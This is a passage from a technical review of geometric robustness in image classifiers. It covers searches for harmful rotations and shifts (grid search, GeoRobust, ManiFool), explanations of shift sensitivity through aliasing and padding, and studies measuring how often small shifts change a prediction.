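The task is position estimation, not classification. The position calculation has no usable gradient, so Theau and Ducoffe gave APGD a differentiable substitute. On 1,000 photographs, the substitute's median error was 238 metres, compared with 201 metres for the original calculation, but it made some very large errors. They attribute APGD's weakness solely to the shape of the loss surface. The substitute may also have contributed, though it can't explain the similar failure on ordinary classifiers.

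### When the grid becomes too large

A grid with n values for each of d parameters has nᵈ points. Barbany Mayor studied affine transformations, which have six parameters because they add a shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling to the rotation and two shifts. Ten values of each give a grid of a million points. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, a grid of 100,000 points took 251 seconds per image on one GPU. At that speed, a million points would take about 42 minutes.

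An adaptive search needs far fewer tries. The numbers below are for ResNet-50, which is 74% accurate on their unaltered ImageNet pictures.

| Transformations | Search | Tries per picture | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation and shifts | GeoRobust | about 1,190 | 46% |
| | Random | 6,000 | 51% |
| | Grid | about 10,000 | 49% |
| Rotation, shifts and scale | GeoRobust | about 1,300 | 46% |
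| | Random | 8,000 | 49% |
| | Grid | 100,000 | 46% |

For rotation and shifts, GeoRobust found failures that a grid eight times the size missed.

Barbany Mayor tried an evolution strategy, which randomly draws a new transformation near the most harmful one found so far and switches to it if it harms the classifier more. The typical distance to the next draw grows by 50% after a success and shrinks by about 10% after a failure. With rotation and shifts on MNIST, ten tries reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 37.6%, and a hundred tries reduced it to 37.9%. Ten independent random tries reduced it to 27.2%, and grid search reduced it to 0%. He suspects that the harmful transformations lie mostly near the limits of the allowed range, while the strategy draws many of its tries closer to the middle. Getting stuck at a local maximum would also explain why another ninety tries didn't help.

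His network was more fragile than Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network, which kept 73% accuracy against ten random tries. It ended in fully connected layers instead of global average pooling.

With all six parameters free, ten random tries reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.16%, so breaking it doesn't require a million-point grid. More tries matter when a network has been trained to resist the attack. A network trained on the worst of ten random transformations kept 76% accuracy against ten tries but only 40% against a hundred, so testing it with only ten would have made it look almost twice as robust.

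Attacks using rotations and shifts need few tries compared with attacks using pixel noise. Trying ten combinations of rotation and shift, chosen without looking at any results, lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93% to 20%. With pixel noise, an attacker without the weights has to find an effective change across thousands of pixels, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) calls a budget of 100 to 200 tries severely limited.

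### ManiFool

The best case for gradients comes from Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*. Their algorithm, ManiFool, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label, without fixed limits on angle or shift. All the transformed versions of a picture form a curved surface in the space of possible pictures, called a manifold, and ManiFool walks along it towards the point where the label changes:

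1. Pick a rival label, and let f be the score of the current label minus the score of the rival. Compute the gradient ∇f with respect to the pixels.
2. Build a matrix J with one column for each parameter, listing how fast each pixel changes as that parameter changes. Project the downhill direction onto the manifold with w = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f.
3. Scale w to the step length that lowers f most, and add a fraction of the previous step. This momentum can carry the search past small bumps.
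4. Convert the step into an actual transformation, such as a small rotation combined with a small shift, and apply it to the picture.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the steps run out, then combine all the steps into one transformation.
6. Do the same for the other likely rival labels and keep the smallest transformation that worked.

The term Jᵀ∇f in the second step is the ordinary gradient with respect to the parameters. The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for their different units, since a radian of rotation changes a picture far more than a pixel of shift. Kanbak and colleagues measure the size of a transformation by splitting the path from the original picture into short pieces, adding up the L2 distances between successive pictures, and dividing the total by the L2 norm of the original. A classifier's invariance score is the average size of the transformations that fool it, so a higher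 score means a more robust classifier.

ManiFool was compared with Manitest, an earlier method by Fawzi and Frossard, on a small CNN using 1,000 MNIST digits. Manitest searches outwards over a grid of transformations and always finds the smallest one on that grid that causes a misclassification.

| Transformations | ManiFool: score | Time per picture | Manitest: score | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
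| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scale and shifts | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scale and shifts | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

ManiFool's transformations were on average between 1% and 9% larger than Manitest's, but with three or four parameters ManiFool was five to ten times as fast, which made it practical to test ImageNet networks. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, deeper networks scored higher than shallower ones in the same family, but ResNet-18 scored lower than VGG-16, which has fewer layers.

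Engstrom and colleagues object that, because the loss has so many low peaks, nobody knows how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search. They also find its score harder to interpret than limits in degrees and pixels. The comparison with Manitest partly answers the first objection, but only on average and for a small network on MNIST. There is no such comparison on ImageNet, where the scores matter most.

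Differences between the attacks help reconcile the two sets of results. ManiFool can keep transforming the image until the classifier is fooled, whereas the gradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues had to succeed with rotations of at most 30° and translations of at most a tenth of the image's width. ManiFool also runs a separate search for each rival label and chooses its step lengths. Such a search can come close, on average, to the smallest transformation that fools the classifier and still miss a narrow band of failures that a grid would hit.

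Paschali, Simson and colleagues later used a version of ManiFool to make extra training images for skin-lesion and mammogram classifiers (*Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, 2019).

### When separate effects don't add up

A gradient gives a linear approximation, in which the combined effect of a small rotation and a small shift is the sum of their separate effects. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that this can fail under bilinear interpolation, even for tiny movements.

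Take a pixel of value 1 with a 0 on either side. Sampling 0.2 pixels to the right gives 0.8, and so does sampling 0.2 pixels to the left. The value falls in both directions, so a single slope can't describe it. For neighbours a on the left and b on the right of a pixel with value c, moving the sampling point by t (less than one pixel either way) changes the value by

$$\frac{b-a}{2}\,t + \frac{a-2c+b}{2}\,|t|$$

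The first term is the usual linear approximation, which is zero in this example. The second term has a sharp corner at t = 0.

Suppose a rotation moves the sampling point 0.2 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.2 pixels to the left. Each alone lowers the value from 1 to 0.8, so adding the separate effects gives 0.6, but together the movements cancel and the value stays at 1. Adding the movements at each pixel before taking the absolute value fixes this error. The errors at different pixels may also cancel when the classifier combines them, and Bounja and Sakat derive the exact condition under which they do.

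They tested how well such approximations predict label changes, using 256 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer ImageNet-style test set, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern CNN. They applied 64 combinations of rotation and shift to each photograph. The shifts were well under a pixel, and the rotations moved the corners by a similar distance. The label changed in 19% of the 16,384 cases. This rate is high because they chose half of the photographs for their small margins. Adding the separate effects gave a wrong prediction in 12.0% of cases, and the combined formula did so in 10.2%. Extrapolating from the network's output on a much smaller movement in the same direction was wrong in 10.0%.

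The combined formula also helps choose an attack. Bounja and Sakat used each approximation to pick one transformation for each of 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, with rotations of up to 0.2° and shifts of up to 0.1 pixels. The transformations picked with the combined formula changed 51 labels, against 41 for those picked with the separate effects.

Modeling the interpolation perfectly would still leave most of the error. On 96 CIFAR-10 images, over the same small range, treating the classifier as linear caused about four times as much error as remained in the interpolation formula. The classifier's response curves noticeably within a fraction of a pixel, so a gradient taken at the original image is of little use to an attacker who may rotate the image by 30°.

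## Sampling theory: why convolutional networks are not shift-invariant

Convolutions treat every position alike, yet a network built from them can fail when a picture is shifted. Azulay and Weiss found an explanation in sampling theory, the part of signal processing that deals with how many measurements a signal needs. *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms* (Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues, 1992) had already described the same fault in wavelet transforms, which split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail. In one example, a wavelet transform represented an input with a single non-zero number, but when the input was moved by one sample, non-zero numbers appeared across several bands.

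### Convolution without a stride

Write r(x) for the value of a feature map at position x, along a single row to keep the notation short. If every layer so far has a stride of one, shifting the picture by δ also shifts the map by δ, so the new map is r₂(x) = r(x − δ). Global pooling adds up the map, and

$$\sum_x r_2(x) = \sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

because the sums contain the same numbers in a different order. (Dividing by the number of positions gives the average.) The proof allows any nonlinear function between the convolutions, provided the network applies the same function at every position. It also assumes that nothing falls off the edge, which is true of cyclic shifts and of an object that stays well inside a blank frame.

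### What a stride changes

Azulay and Weiss imagine a unit that responds only when part of an object, say an eye, is exactly at the centre of the unit's field of view. With a stride of one, the response moves with the eye, and the sum of responses over all positions stays the same. With a stride of two, the layer keeps only the even positions, so the response disappears when the eye is centred on an odd pixel.

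Max pooling has the same problem, as Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows with a row of eight values. Pooling with a window of two and a stride of two takes the larger value of each pair:

```
original          0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1   ->   0 1 0 1
moved one left    0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0   ->   1 1 1 1
```

The global sum doubles from 2 to 4. Zhang splits max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum at every position, which turns the original row into 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and the second keeps every other value. The first step is shift-equivariant. The second gives 0 1 0 1 or 1 1 1 1, depending on which positions it keeps, so the subsampling causes all of the loss of equivariance.

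Shifting the image by two pixels leaves the sum unchanged, and each further stride of two doubles the shift required. Invariance is therefore guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of the total stride, which is the product of all the strides in the network. Five strides of two give a total stride of 32, and only one in 1,024 (32²) whole-pixel shifts is a multiple of 32 in both directions. Azulay and Weiss give the total stride of InceptionResNetV2, a large ImageNet network, as 60, so invariance is guaranteed for only one shift in 3,600.

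Zhang confirmed the pattern in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, using cyclic shifts. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and the period doubled with each further pooling layer. After the fifth and last, it was 32 pixels, the full width of a CIFAR-10 image, and a cyclic shift by that amount leaves the image unchanged.

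### The sampling theorem

The other shifts need not cause any change if the feature map is smooth enough. Any row of numbers is a sum of waves of different frequencies. By the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if each of its waves gets more than two samples per cycle. A stride of s takes one sample every s pixels, so every wave in the map has to be longer than 2s pixels, which is four pixels for a stride of two.

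When a layer subsamples the map, shorter waves reappear as longer ones. *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) explains that pure waves cannot be told apart by their samples if their frequencies differ by a multiple of the sampling rate. For example, a wave with three cycles over eight pixels, cos(2π·3x/8), gives the samples 1, 0, −1, 0 when only every second value is kept. A wave with one cycle gives the same samples. If the original wave moves one pixel to the right, the samples become −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71, the same as if the one-cycle wave had moved three pixels to the left. Zhang compares aliasing to the wheels in films that seem to spin backwards.

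Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, derived how much error this causes. For a very small shift along a row, the squared error is proportional to

$$\sum_n H_n^2\,\big(\mathrm{Alias}(n)-n\big)^2$$

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles and Alias(n) is the frequency at which it appears after sampling. Waves below the limit keep their frequency and add nothing. The wave in the example appears at −1 (the minus sign stands for the reversed direction), so its strength counts 16 times.

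### When pooling survives a stride

Simoncelli and colleagues wrote that nobody can "literally expect translation invariance" from convolution with subsampling, and proposed a weaker property, which they called shiftability. In the version that Azulay and Weiss use, a feature map is shiftable if its values at the sampled positions xᵢ are enough to work out its value everywhere else:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

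B is a fixed interpolation function, which says how much each sample contributes at a given distance. By the sampling theorem, this is possible when the map has no waves shorter than the limit. The individual samples still change when the picture moves, but their sum doesn't. To see this, add up the full map:

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i) = K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

The inner sum K, which equals the stride, is the same for every sample because B is the same curve each time, only centred elsewhere. A shift doesn't change the left side, which is the sum over all positions, so it can't change the sum over the samples either. Global pooling after a stride is therefore invariant if the map is shiftable. To be shiftable, the eye detector has to respond broadly enough that an eye centred on an odd pixel still produces a response at the even positions on either side.

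Blurring a map before subsampling makes it smoother. In Zhang's example, the blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the move and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. The sum is now 3 both times.

This blur keeps the sum of the samples the same after a shift, but it is too weak to make every map shiftable. With a stride of two, the sums over the even and odd positions differ only if the map contains the fastest possible wave, which alternates between plus and minus at every pixel, and these weights remove that wave completely. Simoncelli and colleagues proved that full shiftability is equivalent to a stricter condition, that the sum of the squared samples stays the same for every shift of every input. The blurred samples fail this condition because their sum of squares is 2.5 before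 the move and 2.25 after.

### Why one blur isn't enough

In a system made only of convolutions, a single blur at the start would be enough to prevent aliasing. Convolution makes waves stronger or weaker but never creates a new frequency, so later layers could not bring back the frequencies the blur removed. But the blur would have to remove much of the picture's detail. With a total stride of 32, it could keep only waves longer than 64 pixels, which fit at most three full cycles across a 224-pixel picture.

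Neural networks also contain nonlinear functions, which create new frequencies. For example, squaring a wave produces one of twice the frequency, since cos²(a) = ½ + ½cos(2a). In most networks, a layer adds a learned constant, called the bias, to the signal, and then a rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative values to zero. This leaves a sharp corner where the signal crosses zero, and a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies.

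Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright pixel. They blur it with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value, and apply a ReLU with a bias of −5.

| Step | Original | Moved one pixel left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 (sum 1) | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 (sum 1) |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 (sum 16) | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 (sum 16) |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
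| After the ReLU | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 1 0 0 (sum 1) |

The paper's table has a 6 where this one has a 1, because the last step there is a threshold that passes values above 5 unchanged. In both versions, the blur makes the sums equal and the nonlinear step makes them differ again.

A better blur does not solve the problem. The blur isn't perfect here either (the squared samples add up to 32 and 38), so Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with an ideal filter, which removes every wave above the limit and leaves the rest untouched. The samples of the original are then a single 1 surrounded by zeros. Those of the shifted copy are 0.64 and 0.64 in the middle, with −0.21 on either side and ever smaller values further out. Both rows add up to exactly 1, but a ReLU with a bias of −0.8 turns the first into a single 0.2 and the second into all zeros.

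After a stride of two, a one-pixel shift of the image becomes a half-pixel shift of the feature map. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that ReLU is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts, since it treats each pixel separately, but not to fractional ones. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2021), in *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why by treating the feature map as a continuous signal that the pixels encode. ReLU would be perfectly equivariant if it acted on the continuous signal, but the network applies it only at the sampled points, which are too far apart to capture the sharp corners ReLU creates. Applying ReLU on a finer grid helps, but Michaeli and colleagues point out that no finite grid is fine enough to capture those corners fully.

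The order of the layers therefore matters. Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling a map and then applying convolutions and nonlinear functions gives the same result as applying them at full resolution, with each filter's weights spread s pixels apart, and subsampling at the end. A later layer is not shiftable if its full-resolution counterpart contains waves too short for the stride, no matter how carefully an earlier layer blurred its input. A network that did all its nonlinear work at a stride of one, and only then blurred and subsampled, would avoid this problem. Real networks alternate nonlinear layers with subsampling because working at full resolution takes too much computation.

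Normalisation layers, which rescale feature maps to keep training stable, can also cause aliasing. Scanvic and colleagues proved that such a layer is equivariant to whole-pixel shifts only if its learned scale and offset are the same at every position. For fractional shifts, it must also divide by a standard deviation computed over all positions. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, divides each pixel by that pixel's own standard deviation across the feature maps. This multiplies the signal by a second varying signal, which creates new frequencies. On feature maps from a trained ResNet-18, this layer's error (cosine distance, where 0 means identical) was about 0.000000005 for whole-pixel shifts and 0.0024 for fractional ones. The fractional-shift error is small for one layer, but a deep network contains dozens of such layers.

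### Position leaks in from the border

Even a network without any stride can tell where things are in a picture. Near the edge, a filter reaches beyond the picture, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, show that this gives the position away. Suppose a filter copies the value of each pixel's right-hand neighbour:

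```
bright pixel at the left edge     1 0 0 0   ->   0 0 0 0
bright pixel at the right edge    0 0 0 1   ->   0 0 1 0
```

The first bright pixel has moved out of the frame and the second hasn't, so global pooling gives 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The proof for networks without a stride fails here because the two sums no longer contain the same numbers.

Kayhan and van Gemert also count how many outputs each pixel contributes to. With a filter five pixels wide, a pixel in the middle of a row contributes to five outputs. With the usual zero padding, which keeps the map the same size, the first pixel contributes to three and the second to four. Without padding, the first contributes to one. Wider padding, which applies every filter weight to every pixel, makes every pixel contribute to five.

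In the simplest experiment, the same image patch appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a picture. A network with one layer, a single 5-by-5 filter and global max pooling learned to tell the two cases apart perfectly. A second experiment tested whether networks use absolute position when the task doesn't require it. The network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green block. In the training pictures, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. The table gives accuracy in percent.

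| Border | Test positions as in training | Test positions swapped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zeros, map keeps its size | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Wrapped around (cyclic) | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Zeros, every weight meets every pixel | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With the usual zero padding, the network mostly learned to tell top from bottom instead of learning the order of the colours. The dataset was designed so that position alone gives the answer. This is rarely true of photographs, although sofas tend to be at the bottom and sky at the top.

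The border's effect reaches far into the picture because each layer passes it on to the next. Kayhan and van Gemert added wider and wider black margins around their corner pictures, and a ResNet-18 could still distinguish the corners at 128 pixels from the border. That distance is enough to cover a whole 224-pixel picture, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from the border. BagNet-33, in which each unit sees only 33 by 33 pixels, could not distinguish the corners far from the border.

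Padding and aliasing seem to be largely separate causes of shift sensitivity. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a standard ResNet-34 gave the same label to two random diagonal shifts of an image 87.6% of the time. Wider padding raised this by 2.5 percentage points and blurring before subsampling raised it by 1.6. Doing both raised it by 3.9, close to the 4.1 expected if the two effects were independent and additive.

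### Rotation and new content at the edge

The proofs cover only shifts. *HexaConv* (2018) lists the symmetries of a square pixel grid as whole-pixel shifts, quarter turns and mirror reflections. Most rotations on such a grid require interpolation. The paper instead uses hexagonal pixels, which allow turns of 60° without interpolation.

Rotation also needs a stricter frequency limit. A square grid can represent diagonal waves up to 1.4 times as fine as the finest horizontal ones. Rotating such a diagonal wave to horizontal makes it too fine for the grid. Karras and colleagues therefore limit the frequency equally in all directions and use rotationally symmetric filters, while ordinary classifiers do neither.

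Simoncelli and colleagues extended shiftability to orientation. A filter that measures how fast brightness changes in one direction is shiftable in orientation, because its response at any angle θ is cos θ times the horizontal response plus sin θ times the vertical one. Two filters are therefore enough to compute the response at every angle, but an ordinary CNN has no built-in step that combines their responses this way.

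Some networks build in rotation equivariance by applying rotated copies of each filter. *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) shows that subsampling can break this property too. For example, in a row of four positions, a stride of two keeps the first and third, but after a half turn those positions hold the values that were in the fourth and second. *Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing* (2025) generalises the sampling theorem to any finite set of symmetries, including quarter turns, and derives a matching blur.

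For other angles, aliasing is only part of the error. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, rotated MNIST digits by about 115° and fed them to a model designed to be equivariant to rotation. Even without subsampling, the model's feature map differed from the correctly rotated one by 13% of its size. Subsampling raised the error to 22%, and blurring before subsampling reduced it to 15%. At quarter turns the error was zero. Interpolation therefore contributed more to the error here than subsampling did.

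The theory doesn't cover crop shifts either, because they replace one strip of the scene with another. A one-pixel shift replaces only 1 of 224 columns, so the direct effect of the new content is probably small in most pictures, but no theorem here bounds it. Zhang avoided this effect on CIFAR-10 by using cyclic shifts, so any loss of equivariance there must come from the network itself. For ImageNet he used crop shifts, which are closer to how people train and test these networks.

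### How much aliasing a trained network has

Sampling theory gives conditions for exact invariance, but it doesn't predict how often a network that violates them will change its label. That depends on the learned weights. In the bright-pixel example, a ReLU with a bias of 0 instead of −5 would have left both sums at 8. Training could also favour smooth filters that pass little fine detail to the next stride.

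Training could equally favour aliasing. Karras and colleagues studied networks that generate pictures of faces, and found that fur and hair stayed fixed to the same pixels while the head moved. The networks had amplified faint traces of the pixel grid and used them to determine positions. Classification depends less on the exact position of every hair, so a classifier may not learn to do the same.

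Gruver and colleagues traced the error in trained classifiers layer by layer, using 100 ImageNet pictures and very small shifts. In the CNNs, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinear functions, as the theory predicts. In vision transformers, the largest source was the first step, which cuts the picture into patches. A ResNet-50 had almost the same breakdown for rotations as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing matters for both. The breakdowns show how much each layer contributes to a continuous error in the network's output, and a small error changes the label only when two labels have nearly equal scores. In Azulay and Weiss's direct tests, one-pixel shifts changed the label in between a few percent and about 30% of cases, depending on the network and on how they placed the picture in the frame.

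## Measurement studies: how often a small shift changes the prediction

A network's failure rate depends partly on what a study counts as a failure, so the same network can look stable by one measure and fragile by another. A study can count how often the predicted label changes, measure how far the predicted probabilities move, or search for the most harmful shift or the smallest harmful one.

### Measures for a single shift

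Write C(x) for the label the network predicts for a picture x, and p with the index c for the probability it gives to label c. For a picture x and its shifted copy τ(x), Azulay and Weiss compute

$$P(\text{change}) = \Pr\big[C(\tau(x)) \neq C(x)\big], \qquad \text{MAC} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|p_c(\tau(x)) - p_c(x)\big| \ \text{ with } c = C(x)$$

One measure is the probability that the predicted label changes. The other, the mean absolute change (MAC), is the average absolute change in the probability of the label predicted for the first picture. The two measures are used together because the label can change even when the probabilities barely do. If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a change of 0.01 in each is enough to swap them. A probability can also fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the label.

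Consistency counts the cases in which the label stays the same. Michaeli and colleagues compare the original picture with one random shift, so their consistency is simply 1 − P(change). Zhang compares two random shifts of the same picture. If the network gives label c at a share q of all positions, with one such share for each label, the picture's consistency is

$$\Pr\big[C(\tau_1(x)) = C(\tau_2(x))\big] = \sum_c q_c^2$$

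For example, a picture labelled "otter" at 90% of positions and "beaver" at 10% scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

Neither MAC nor consistency depends on whether the label is right. A network that called every picture a golf ball would be perfectly consistent. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, avoid this by considering only pictures that the network gets right to begin with. Their measure is the conditional accuracy

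$$R = \Pr\big[C(x') = y \mid C(x) = y\big]$$

where y is the correct label and x′ is the altered picture.

### Why the average and the worst case diverge

Even rare failures can greatly reduce adversarial accuracy if they are independent. An image can be shifted by up to three whole pixels along each axis in 48 ways. If each shift had an independent 1% chance of changing the predicted label, only about 62% of images (0.99⁴⁸) would keep their label under all 48.

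If the label changes are not independent, the same 1% average is consistent with almost any survival rate from 52% to 99%. The rate would be 99% if the same 1% of the pictures changed label at every shift, and 52% if no picture changed label more than once, since the failures would then be spread over 48% of the pictures.

Failures under different shifts of the same image are strongly correlated. Michaeli and colleagues found that ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, kept its label in 94.8% of cases after one random cyclic shift by whole pixels. Its accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 76.6% when an image had to be classified correctly under each of 961 shifts. If the shifts had acted independently at the one-shift rate, almost no image would have kept its label under all of them.

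So only about 5 or 6 in every 100 pictures go from right to wrong at one or more shifts on that grid. The label changes in an average of 5.2% of cases, so these pictures would have to fail at nearly every shift to account for all the changes. Many of the changes therefore probably occur among the 18% of pictures that the network already gets wrong, with one wrong label replacing another.

Consistency is still a rough guide to the worst case. *Alias-Free ViT* reports both for two sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, taking the worst case over 169 whole-pixel cyclic shifts.

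| Network | Consistency | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCiT-Nano | 83.7% | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 91.4% | 82.0% | 70.9% |
| ConvNeXt (961 shifts) | 94.8% | 82.1% | 76.6% |

Another option is to report the gap between the best and worst positions. In *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022) measured this gap for a program that finds words in photographs. They shifted each photograph horizontally by up to 16 pixels either way, using only photographs in which all the text stayed visible. The detection score, which reflects both missed words and false alarms, differed by about 13 points between the best and worst positions on one dataset and by about 22 on another.

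### The smallest transformation that changes the label

Fawzi and Frossard set no limit on the transformation and measure how far a picture has to move before its label changes. Their method, Manitest, gives a picture I the score

$$\Delta(I) = \min_{\tau}\ \frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|_2} \quad \text{subject to } C(I_\tau) \neq C(I)$$

Here e means no transformation, I with the index τ is the transformed picture, and d is the length of the shortest path between the two through other transformed versions. The length of a path γ is

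$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \Big\|\frac{d}{dt}\, I_{\gamma(t)}\Big\|_2\, dt$$

which adds up the L2 distances between successive pictures along the way. Take a single white pixel on a black background and slide it sideways with bilinear interpolation. After one pixel, the ordinary L2 distance from the original is √2, or about 1.4, and after five pixels it is still 1.4. The path length grows by √2 with every pixel and reaches 7.1 after five.

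Manitest searches outward through a grid of transformations in order of path length. Neighbouring grid points differed by half a pixel of translation, 9° of rotation or a tenth of the image's scale. Harmful angles often lie in narrow ranges that a 9° step can miss, so the scores may overstate tolerance of rotation.

The table gives the average scores on MNIST, where a higher score means greater invariance. A support vector machine (SVM) is an older method that finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and a radial kernel allows that boundary to be curved. A scattering transform uses fixed filters designed so that its output changes little when the image shifts.

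| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Shifts, rotation and scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| CNN with two layers | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Scattering transform | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers are almost equally accurate, but the scattering transform tolerates larger shifts, so test accuracy alone doesn't determine invariance. Architecture alone doesn't determine it either, since adding randomly transformed digits to the training set raised the radial SVM's score by about half, which put it above the CNN trained without them.

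### One-pixel shifts on ImageNet

Azulay and Weiss tested six pretrained CNNs on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. They applied one fixed change to each picture, without searching for a harmful one. Three of their four protocols were the one-pixel shifts described earlier: moving a crop window, moving a shrunken picture inside a black frame, and moving it inside an inpainted frame. The fourth kept the shrunken picture in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels.

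The table covers five of the six networks, which came from PyTorch and Keras. The mean absolute change is in percentage points.

| Network | Label changed, crop | Label changed, black frame | MAC, crop | MAC, black frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| VGG-16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 5.8 | 9.3 |
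| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 | 7.9 |

Switching from a crop to a black frame at least doubles the rate of changed labels for every network. The size of the embedded picture probably matters more than the black pixels. When Azulay and Weiss varied that size, the more modern networks changed their label about 10% of the time near 220 pixels and about 30% of the time near 100 pixels. The networks had mostly seen objects at larger sizes in training.

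How often the prediction changes also depends on the software package. The two versions of ResNet-50 have nearly the same design, but under the crop protocol one changes its prediction more than twice as often as the other.

These differences led to a dispute over Azulay and Weiss's conclusion that modern networks are less invariant than older ones. Gu and colleagues moved the crop window and found the opposite, that the more accurate of their 24 networks were also more robust to shifts. They attribute the disagreement to the embedding protocol, which presents pictures unlike those used in training. The PyTorch crop results above support neither trend, since the three networks are within a percentage point of each other.

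ConvNeXt's predictions were slightly less consistent under random half-pixel shifts (92.0%) than under whole-pixel ones (94.8%). When Michaeli and colleagues tested a grid of fractional shifts of no more than one pixel, ConvNeXt's worst-case accuracy was 77.8%, only about one percentage point higher than over the 961 whole-pixel shifts.

Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the kind of shift. In the *Alias-Free ViT* experiments, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than any other tested network under crop shifts of up to six pixels, but it did better than three transformers with more built-in spatial structure under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel.

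The choice of shift distances also matters, because strides produce a periodic pattern of failures. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* found regular bands of failures in VGG-type networks even with global average pooling. A test that used only even shifts could miss most of this pattern in a network that pools in steps of two.

### Typical and unusual pictures

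Photographers tend to centre their subjects and fill the frame. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. They suspected that networks learn to ignore shifts only in pictures like these.

To test this, they measured how typical each picture was. They correlated the list of numbers that ResNet-50 computes for the picture just before its final layer with the lists for all the training pictures, then averaged the correlations for the ten nearest neighbours.

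With the crop protocol, the chance that a one-pixel shift changed the label was close to zero for the most typical pictures and nearly 30% for the least typical. That range is about as wide as the range across all networks and protocols. The pattern was similar in all three networks tested, although the measure of typicality came from only one of them.

Unusual pictures also tend to get less confident predictions, which a small movement can more easily reverse. This explains part of the pattern but probably not all of it, because the mean absolute change also rose as typicality fell. Confidence also predicted stability, but apparently less well than typicality did.

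Michaeli and colleagues tested shifts of a fraction of a pixel on ImageNet pictures that had been artificially degraded, for example by noise or blur. In networks with no built-in guarantee against such shifts, the relative loss of accuracy from shifting grew from 5% to as much as 23% as the degradation became more severe.

### Sensitivity and depth

Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on the output of each of several intermediate layers in three networks to find out where invariance is lost. For classifiers trained on early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose with depth, as sampling theory would suggest, since deeper layers come after more strides and nonlinear functions.

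Fawzi and Frossard had found the reverse on CIFAR-10, where Manitest invariance scores rose with each added layer, from one to three. The third layer reduced the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the score strongly.

The two results are compatible because Manitest compared three small networks by the size of transformation each could tolerate, while the one-pixel test compared layers within much deeper networks. A classifier attached to an early layer is also probably far less accurate, and its predictions can be stable even if they are often wrong.

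### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues measure how fast a network's output changes at the very start of a shift. For any part f of the network, they shift the input by a small distance t, apply f, shift the output back, and take the derivative:

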